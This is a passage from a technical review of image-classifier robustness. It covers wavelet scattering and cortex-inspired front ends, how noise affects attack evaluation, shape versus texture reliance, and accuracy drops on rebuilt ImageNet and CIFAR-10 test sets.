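Fixed filters are most useful when data are scarce. In *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations*, Bruna and Mallat (2011) combined fixed wavelet filters with a simple classifier to recognize MNIST digits. With 300 training images, the error was 5.9%, compared with 7.2% for a learned convolutional network. With 60,000 images, the learned network had the lower error, 0.53% compared with 0.74%.

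### What the guarantees cover

Mallat proves that, with suitably scaled wavelets, the transform S never moves two images further apart:

$$\|S(x)-S(x')\|\ \le\ \|x-x'\|$$

The filters split an image's energy without adding any, so filtering can't increase the distance between two images. Taking magnitudes can't either, because $\big||a|-|b|\big|\le|a-b|$. An attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 changes an image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 norm, so it can shift the scattering features by at most 1.74.

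Another guarantee concerns deformations, which move the points of an image instead of changing their brightness. If τ(u) is the displacement at point u, the deformed image $x_\tau$ satisfies

$$\|S(x_\tau)-S(x)\|\ \le\ C\,m\,\|x\|\,\big(2^{-J}\max|\tau|+\max|\nabla\tau|\big)$$

where m is the number of layers and C is a constant. The features change little if the displacement is small compared with the averaging window and the stretching is mild. This makes the transform useful for handwriting, but an ℓ∞ attack is usually not a deformation, so only the distance guarantee limits its effect.

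Even that guarantee does not protect the classifier that uses the features. Suppose an image has just two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and consider this transform T and classifier g:

$$T(x_1,x_2)=(x_1/10,\;x_2/10)$$
$$g(z_1,z_2)=\text{sign}(z_1+1000\,z_2)$$

T brings all images ten times closer together. The image (1, 0.01) has a score of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so its label is +1. Changing $x_2$ to −0.01 moves the features by only 0.002, but the score falls to −0.9 and the label flips. A classifier that used only the sign of $z_1$ would have kept the label +1 under any change to this image smaller than 1.

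Standard training could make the same mistake with scattering features. In photographs that Bruna and Mallat measured with J = 2, the second-order features held only 0.35% of the energy, although they make up 64 of the 81 maps. If these faint features help predict the label, a network can give them large weights. The distance guarantee also doesn't set a minimum distance between classes. Bruna and Mallat point out that a wider averaging window makes images of the same class more alike but can bring different classes closer together.

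### A first layer modelled on the visual cortex

VOneNet combines fixed filters with noise. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses were more accurate under weak attacks (correlation 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

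They then replaced the first block of several networks with a fixed model of this part of the cortex:

- 512 Gabor filters, which are striped patches much like wavelets, have sizes, directions and stripe widths drawn from measurements of real neurons.
- Half the filters imitate simple cells, which set negative outputs to zero. The others imitate complex cells, which combine two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, much like the magnitude step in scattering.
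- Random noise then changes every output. Its variance equals the output's size, as is roughly true of the number of times a neuron fires.

Standard training fits the remaining layers, and the noise stays on during both training and testing. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a ResNet-50 with this front end kept about 30% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, while an ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 1%. But at 4/255, the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, the network with the front end was also close to chance.

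Dapello and colleagues found that much of the robustness came from noise, but that adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 did not have the same effect. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer questioned this comparison. If the ResNet's outputs were larger than the cortex model's, the same noise would disturb them less, and the test would understate the effect of noise alone. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes a successor to the cortex model that adds earlier stages of visual processing, intended to help with corrupted images.

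### Replacing the cortex with wavelets

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the cortex model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and then replaced it with wavelet scattering. Each front end took the place of the first layer in a small network with three convolutional layers. They also tried fixed filters with random weights. All the networks had standard training except the one in the top row, which had an ordinary learned first layer and adversarial training. PGD took 20 steps, and the Gaussian noise had the same standard deviation for every feature:

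| Front end | Noise | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, adversarial training | none | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
| Cortex model | none | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Cortex model | neuron-like | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Cortex model | Gaussian, 0.35 | 63.0% | 1.7% | 0.01% | 7.2% |
| Random filters | none | 68.7% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Random filters | neuron-like | 68.3% | 5.8% | 0.07% | 11.3% |
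| Random filters | Gaussian, 0.35 | 64.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 5.4% |
| Scattering | none | 76.4% | 6.0% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.10 | 56.3% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.20 | 46.1% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.35 | 36.0% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 33.5% |

Scattering without noise gave the highest clean accuracy and almost no robustness. As in the toy example, the attack can shift the features only slightly, but the learned layers respond strongly to the shift. Setting the first layer by hand was therefore not enough to protect a network with standard training.

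Scattering with noise did much better than the cortex model under PGD but did not match adversarial training. With noise of 0.10, its clean accuracy was almost the same as the adversarially trained network's (56.3% against 58.1%), but its accuracy under PGD was about 11 points lower. More noise raised PGD accuracy by only 4 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 10.

### What the filters and the noise contribute

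Noise with random filters gave no robustness under PGD, and neither did scattering without noise. Scattering with noise reached about 25% accuracy under PGD. The strength of the noise was not comparable between the front ends, so these results don't show that noise only works with the right filters. Gaussian noise of 0.35 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points with the random filters, about 1 point with the cortex model, and 40 points with scattering. The noise must have hidden far more of the information in the scattering features, probably because those features are smaller.

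The NeurIPS reviewer raised the same problem about VOneNet. A fairer test would increase the noise behind the random filters until clean accuracy also fell to about 46%, and then run PGD. Su and Kempe did not report such a test, so the filters could help mainly by making the features small relative to the noise.

There is also a reason to expect noise to work better with a stable transform. Suppose a network adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the features and gives the right label for a share p of noise draws. If an attack shifts the features by at most Δ, the network still gives the right label for a share of at least

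$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Delta/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scattering limits Δ to the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, but random filters can magnify it. With σ = 0.2 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, for example, an image with p = 99% keeps its label on at least 86% of draws, whatever the attack.

At 8/255, however, Δ could be as large as 1.74, or 8.7 standard deviations of the noise, so the formula guarantees practically nothing. The true limit on Δ is lower, because the transform keeps only every fourth position in each direction, which shrinks the features further. Su and Kempe did not calculate that limit, so their evidence of robustness at this budget comes entirely from attacks.

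### Attacking a randomised network

The AutoAttack results show that some of those attacks were too weak. AutoAttack should usually find at least as many errors as 20 steps of PGD, and it did on the networks without noise. On every noisy network in the table, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under either PGD or single-step FGSM. For scattering with noise of 0.20, accuracy was 39.9% under AutoAttack, 24.8% under PGD and 26.2% under FGSM.

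Robust accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under the most successful attack. This network's 39.9% under AutoAttack is therefore an overestimate, because PGD lowers its accuracy to 24.8%. Under AutoAttack alone, the network looks more robust than the adversarially trained one, which scores 26.2%, but comparing each network's lowest score reverses the order. AutoAttack's failure does not prove that PGD also failed, but it shows that noise hindered at least one attack, so 24.8% could also be too high.

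Noise makes gradients unreliable. Each time the network processes an image, it draws new noise ξ, and the gradient changes. The attacker can average the gradient over k draws:

$$\hat g_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y;\xi_i)$$

The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$. This matters because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel value is a tenth as large as the standard deviation of a single draw, and the errors are Gaussian. One draw then gives the right sign 54% of the time, ten draws 62%, and a hundred draws 84%. If all the pixel values are alike, the expected effect of one step on the loss is 8%, 25% and 68% of what it would be with the true gradient. Repeated steps also average out some of the noise, but the attack may need many.

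Su and Kempe averaged gradients over ten noise draws per PGD step, and they ran the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which also averages gradients. The remaining test is to increase the draws to 100 or 1,000, with more steps and random restarts, until accuracy stops falling. The attacker should then try the finished image on many new noise draws, because an image can fool the network on one draw and fail on the next.

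Dapello and colleagues ran checks of this kind on VOneNet at 1/255. Averaging over ten draws instead of using one reduced accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%. In a wider search on 500 images, using 128 draws and a better step size reduced it to 26.0%, and running PGD for 1,000 steps made little further difference. These results are good evidence that the robustness at 1/255 is real. They do not establish how strong the attacks on the scattering networks were, because those networks had a different front end and were attacked with a budget eight times larger.

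Removing the noise during the attack can separate the noise's effect on the attacker from its effect on training. When Dapello and colleagues did this, VOneNet kept much of its robustness. They concluded that training with noise had taught the later layers to rely on more robust features. The same test on a scattering network would show how much of the 24.8% depends on making the attacker's gradients noisy.

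The same doubt applies to the 76.63% robust accuracy that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports for another randomised network, because it was measured with this version of AutoAttack. The score may be right, but the attack can miss errors that PGD, and even FGSM, would find.

### Using the difference to detect attacks

Xue, Wu and Abhayaratne (2025), in *On the adversarial robustness of hand-crafted features*, used scattering alongside a deep network instead of in front of it. They found that attacks disturb scattering features less than the network's own features, and built a score from the difference. On ImageNet, the score detected several types of attack with an average accuracy of 87.28%. They also used it during training to penalise a network's sensitivity to pixel changes more strongly when an image looked adversarial.

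The results agree with Su and Kempe's. Scattering features can be stable enough to reveal an attack even though a classifier trained on them is easy to fool.

As a defence, the detector has to work against an attacker who knows about it. If D is the detector's score, with higher values for more suspicious images, such an attacker could maximise

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

where λ sets how much importance to give to avoiding detection. Most detectors are vulnerable to attacks that fool the classifier and the detector together. The 87.28% is evidence of security only if the attacks behind it included ones designed to evade the score. Otherwise, it shows only that ordinary attacks leave a recognisable trace.

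### Letting the data adjust the wavelets

In *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), the filters are still wavelets, but training adjusts each one's size, direction, stripe width and shape. The same filters changed differently on different datasets. After training on 1,188 images from each dataset, the filters for CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays had become more selective about direction, while those for a set of surface textures had become less selective. The researchers suspect that recognising objects depends more on edges than recognising textures does. The adjusted filters also gave higher accuracy than the fixed ones when training images were scarce.

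On all three datasets, training moved the filters away from the standard arrangement, which covers the range of frequencies evenly. Mallat's distance guarantee requires that the filters not amplify any frequency, so it no longer holds automatically once training can change them. Stability to deformations stayed about the same in practice, but a filter can be stable to small deformations and still amplify an adversarial perturbation. Filters that started with random settings became more like the standard wavelets during training, so learning from the data partly recovers the first layer that the designers derived mathematically.

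## Suppressing shape, texture and colour

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape, texture and colour usually indicate the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them a network used. Researchers try to find out by making them conflict or by removing one. These changes are large and visible, and they aren't optimised to fool a particular network, so the results measure feature reliance. Linking that reliance to adversarial vulnerability requires separate evidence.

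### Images with conflicting cues

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) designed the best-known test, described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, from 16 everyday classes, to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape label 95.9% of the time. This share, known as shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

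To test whether the training images caused the texture bias, the researchers redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They also trained a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of restyled ones. Tiny patches are therefore enough for a classifier to do fairly well on ImageNet, but mostly not on the restyled images.

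Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also traced the bias mainly to the data. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, labelled by either shape or texture. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, so convolution itself does not prevent a network from using shape.

Much of the texture bias came from how the training recipe altered the photographs. Standard ImageNet training crops each photograph at random, which often cuts off part of the object's outline. Using centre crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The photographs and labels were the same throughout, so the features a network relies on depend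 on how images are altered during training as well as on the dataset.

### What a forced choice measures

Shape bias ignores every answer that matches neither cue. If a network gives the shape label on a share s of the images and the texture label on a share t, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{s}{s+t}$$

Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 chose the label matching the shape for 11.7% of the images (s) and the label matching the texture for 48.4% (t), which gives a shape bias, s/(s + t), of 19.5%. This calculation excludes the other 39.9% of the images, for which the model chose neither label.

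A more basic limitation is that the test measures which cue wins a conflict, and a network may not need that cue when there is no conflict. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, with texture worth 3 points and shape worth 2. On an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network always gives the texture label and has a shape bias of 0%. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other class gets none, so the network loses no accuracy.

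*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds three objections to the images and the procedure. Style transfer carries over colour and small pieces of shape along with the texture. It also fills the background with the texture, so the texture's class takes up more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

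### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information from ordinary images and measured how much accuracy remained. They used these operations:

- Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the squares at random. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape of an object. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of a head.
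- Bilateral filtering smooths away texture while trying to keep edges.
- Greyscale conversion removes colour.

For a grey image x, the bilateral filter replaces the value at pixel p with a weighted average over the pixels q around it:

$$\hat x(p)=\frac1Z\sum_q \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x(p)-x(q)|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\,x(q)$$

Z makes the weights add up to 1. The left-hand factor gives more weight to nearby pixels, and the other gives more weight to pixels of similar brightness, so the filter smooths a dog's fur more than the edge between the dog and the sky. In the main experiment, σ_c was 170 on a scale from 0 to 255. At that setting, the brightness factor is 0.99 for a difference of 20 steps and 0.61 for a difference of 170, so the filter softens strong edges too.

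Relative accuracy compares a network's accuracy before and after suppression, allowing for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{suppressed}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A value of 1 means suppression did not hurt the network's performance, and 0 means performance fell to chance. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average over the 1,000 classes was 0.24 with local shape suppressed and 0.62 with texture suppressed. Suppressing local shape hurt performance more than suppressing texture in 88.0% of the classes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias.

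They also tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 images from 16 broad classes. For this comparison they simply divided accuracy after suppression by accuracy before it:

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
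| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP (trained on web images with captions) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The two ResNet-50s share an architecture and were trained on the same photographs, but the 6 by 6 shuffle did far less damage to the one with modern training. The dataset alone therefore does not determine which features a network relies on. Shuffling may have done less damage because modern training pastes rectangles from one photograph into another and erases parts of photographs, which creates sharp artificial borders like those from shuffling.

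These borders considerably reduce accuracy by themselves. Burgert and colleagues drew the borders of an 8 by 8 shuffle onto images without moving the patches. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these images, compared with 0.07 when the patches moved too. Some of the accuracy lost under shuffling therefore comes from the borders rather than from missing shape, though moving the patches lowers accuracy further.

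### Everyday, medical and satellite images

To see whether feature reliance depends on the dataset, Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on five datasets from each of three fields. The everyday datasets include ImageNet, flowers and pets. The medical ones include blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The remote-sensing ones show land from above.

Networks for everyday images lost the most accuracy when shuffling removed local shape, and little when filtering removed texture or colour. Most medical networks depended heavily on colour, except on the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for remote sensing depended the most on texture and also lost accuracy without colour, perhaps because a field or a residential area has a characteristic surface but no fixed outline.

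Most of the everyday networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the others started from random weights. When the remote-sensing networks also started from ImageNet weights, they relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour, but the overall pattern remained. The dataset used for earlier training can therefore affect which features a network relies on later.

Differences between classes give further evidence. On ImageNet, the classes least dependent on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, all of which have repeated patterns. A difference in architecture or training recipe can't explain why these classes differ from the rest, because the same network labels them all.

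The comparison doesn't show why accuracy fell. Smoothing a satellite image may erase the only visible difference between two crops, so that no classifier could tell them apart. Or the difference may survive in a form that the network never learned to use. Training new networks on the smoothed images would distinguish these cases, as it did for Jo and Bengio's filtered photographs. The dataset influences what the network relies on in both cases, but only in the second could the network have learned to use other features that survive smoothing.

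### Matching the amount of damage

The same problem affects the comparison between shape and texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling and smoothing may remove different amounts of class information, so a larger drop need not mean greater reliance. Burgert and colleagues' own measurements suggest a mismatch, since bilateral filtering left 52% of the texture but a 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. These percentages are not on a common scale either. Moving a whole image five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape score, although the object is just as recognisable.

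Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how well the classes stay apart after each operation. They described each image with fixed wavelet features and used the unaltered images to find up to 15 directions that best separate the 16 classes. They then placed the suppressed images in the same space. If $z_i$ is the position of image i, $\mu_k$ the average of the $n_k$ images in class k, and μ the average of all images, the separation is

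$$J=\frac{\sum_k n_k\|\mu_k-\mu\|^2}{\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\|z_i-\mu_k\|^2}$$

The numerator grows as the classes move apart, and the denominator grows as the images within each class spread out. The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is the share of this separation that an operation destroys:

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring halves the distances between the class averages and leaves the spread within classes unchanged, J falls to a quarter of its original value and SDI is 0.75.

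They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image like a rubber sheet. They varied the strength of both and compared settings with similar SDI. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded the opposite.

But Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as the calibration. Before any matching, at one representative setting for each operation, the networks kept these shares of their accuracy:

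| Network | Blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Blur did more damage to four of the five models even before matching, so matching reversed the order only for EfficientNet. Much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues may come from replacing patch shuffling with a gentler operation that adds no borders. Applying SDI to shuffling and bilateral filtering would show how much the calibration contributes.

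SDI may also overstate how much class information distortion removes. Its wavelet features record where each pattern lies in the image, so distortion can change them a great deal while the object stays easy to recognise. Matching by SDI would then pair a strong blur with a mild distortion. Measuring the SDI of a five-pixel shift would test this.

The fit raises a similar concern because it uses up to 512 components from only 800 images. If those components were Gaussian noise, J would still be about 1.9 on the images used for the fit, but only about 0.02 on new ones. Part of the separation between clean images may therefore be specific to these 800, and anything that moves an image away from its clean copy would reduce it. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation and limit their conclusion to the operations, networks, images and features they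 tested.

It is therefore unclear whether these networks rely more on shape or texture. Comparing networks under a single operation is safer, because every network receives the same altered images. The gap between the two ResNet-50s does not depend on treating shuffling and smoothing as equivalent, and neither does Jiang and colleagues' finding that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks.

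### Shape reliance after adversarial training

If reliance on texture makes networks vulnerable, adversarially trained networks should rely on it less. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that they do. They trained ResNet-18s on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, and tested them on versions restyled as paintings. They also included a standard network that they had deliberately left underfitted, to check whether lower clean accuracy could explain the results. The last column counts only images that the network had labelled correctly before restyling:

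| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy on restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 76.5% | 7.5% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 72.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% |

All the adversarially trained networks did better on restyled images than the standard ones. But among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on these images fell slightly as robust accuracy rose from 1.7% to 31.2%, so tolerance of changed textures can't explain robustness at 8/255. The networks trained with smaller budgets may well resist smaller attacks, which the table does not cover. The effect of patch shuffling matched robustness more closely, since in most of the tests it reduced accuracy more for networks trained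 against stronger attacks.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) found that adversarial training raised average shape bias from about 25% to 67% across three architectures. ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD attack rose from 0.4% to 36.1%. Its accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, fell from 56.9% to 48.8%, counting only photographs that both the standard and adversarially trained networks labelled correctly when unaltered. Accuracy on corrupted images also fell for GoogLeNet but rose for AlexNet. A network can therefore become more reliant on shape and more robust to attack while getting worse on corrupted images.

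They also found that adversarial training had generally made the networks' filters smoother, and that in AlexNet the smoother first-layer filters blocked pixel noise. Many individual units had come to detect simple colours and textures instead of objects. This suggests that the shape bias could be a side effect of suppressing fine detail to resist attacks, which also removes fine texture but leaves large outlines. The results do not show that using outlines made the networks robust.

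### Raising shape reliance directly

To test whether shape reliance causes robustness, researchers need to increase that reliance without adversarial training. Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding their restyled photographs to the ordinary training set. This lowered a ResNet-50's error score on 15 kinds of corruption from 76.7 to 69.3, which they attributed to the model's greater reliance on shape.

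But restyling also exposes a network to much more varied images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects by training on edge maps, line drawings that keep an object's contours and remove its texture. They used 20 ImageNet classes, and all the networks reached about 87% clean accuracy after further training that included ordinary photographs:

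| Added training images | Shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and restyled photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The network that was most accurate on corrupted images gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves accuracy and that the extra shape bias is a by-product.

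In another experiment, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift the outputs of its normalisation layers. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy under blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and adjusting them on restyled images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had apparently already learned features that could support both improvements, but gave them little weight. This fits the selection reading, in which the training images influence which of the available features a network uses.

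*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that as shape bias rose, networks usually did better on images with changed styles and worse on noisy ones. Like Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, this result concerns images that were not optimised to fool the network. The direct test would be to run PGD on the networks trained with edge maps and see whether their robust accuracy exceeds a standard network's.

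Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, included PGD in a comparison of 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Trends among the adversarially trained networks often differed from those among the rest, so pooling the two groups can produce a correlation that does not hold within either. Accuracy under PGD was unrelated to accuracy on most of the other test sets, including those with corruptions. They conclude that neither shape bias nor the frequency biases they measured can alone explain how well a network generalises. Similarly, Shao and colleagues gained little or no robust accuracy when they shifted frequency reliance directly.

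Whether a feature is shape or texture also does not determine whether it is robust. A zebra's stripes are texture, but their contrast is too strong for a change of 8/255 to remove them. A faint outline is shape, and the same change can erase it or change the direction of its edges, as the HOG example showed. A network that relies on shape can therefore still be easy to attack if it detects shape from faint edges.

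## New test sets and noisy images

Restyling, filtering and shuffling alter existing photographs, but classifiers also lose accuracy on separately collected, unaltered ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured this loss by repeating the procedures that had produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets and running existing classifiers on the new images.

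### Rebuilding two test sets

For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original dataset came from, and matched the original's mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the images, a job that paid students had done for the original.

For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original test images, so the researchers could choose 10,000 new images with similar selection frequencies to the originals. These are some of the accuracies:

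| Dataset | Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
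| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Straight lines describe most of the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-72.7\%$$
$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%$$

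Both slopes are above 1, so a gain on the original test set came with a larger gain on the new one.

### Why accuracy fell

Chance can't explain drops this large, since random sampling of 10,000 images should move an accuracy by no more than about 1 point. The results also count against a more worrying explanation, that years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the original test images. The newest classifiers would have gained the most from that tuning, so their advantage should have shrunk on new images, but it grew. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have lowered every classifier's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

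They think the likeliest cause is a difference in the images. To see how much the selection of images matters, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 |
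| Ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. However, selection frequency does not fully explain the original drop. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than the matched set, so the matched set should have been slightly easier. Measurement noise may be part of the reason. With around ten workers per picture, some doubtful pictures score high by chance, and a pool with more doubtful pictures will contain more of these.

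Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how the linear pattern could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct label is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

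If the new test set has a higher average difficulty but the same spread, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The accuracies in the table fit this closely, with falls of 0.44 to 0.47 for the four CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.31 to 0.36 for the four ImageNet ones. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 network lost as much as the random features did. Its accuracy dropped only 2.9 points because it started so close to 100%.

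Random features and Fisher vectors were the best methods before convolutional networks, and neither learns its features by backpropagation. Their similar losses suggest that learned features are not especially sensitive to this shift. The model does not identify what makes the new images harder. People don't seem to find them harder, at least on CIFAR-10. A small test on that dataset found no significant difference in human accuracy, even on the new images that were hardest for the networks.

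### Effective robustness

Because accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on the new one, a better classifier can look more robust without losing any less to the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as accuracy beyond what the trend predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

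Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the expected accuracy on the shifted set, based on a line fitted to 78 standard ImageNet networks after rescaling the accuracies. For example, the large network EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent scored 88.3% on the original ImageNet test set. The trend predicts a drop of 8.6 points on the rebuilt set, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so ρ is 1.1 points.

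Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, including 86 designed or trained to be robust. Few had much effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Among the more accurate networks, the main exceptions were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, but some networks trained on that much data had no effective robustness.

Adversarial training helped little with this shift. A ResNet-50 trained against attacks of 4/255 had a ρ of 0.5 points. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness to PGD had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on the rebuilt set. Recht and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fell almost exactly on the line for the other classifiers. Robustness to small attacks and robustness to newly collected photographs therefore seem largely separate.

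The result was different for video. In one test, a classifier must correctly label a chosen frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. This resembles an attack, since the frames differ only slightly and one mislabelled frame counts as failure. Adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But they were less accurate on the chosen frames, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still did worse on this test than an ordinary one, by 8.5 points and 0.7 points.

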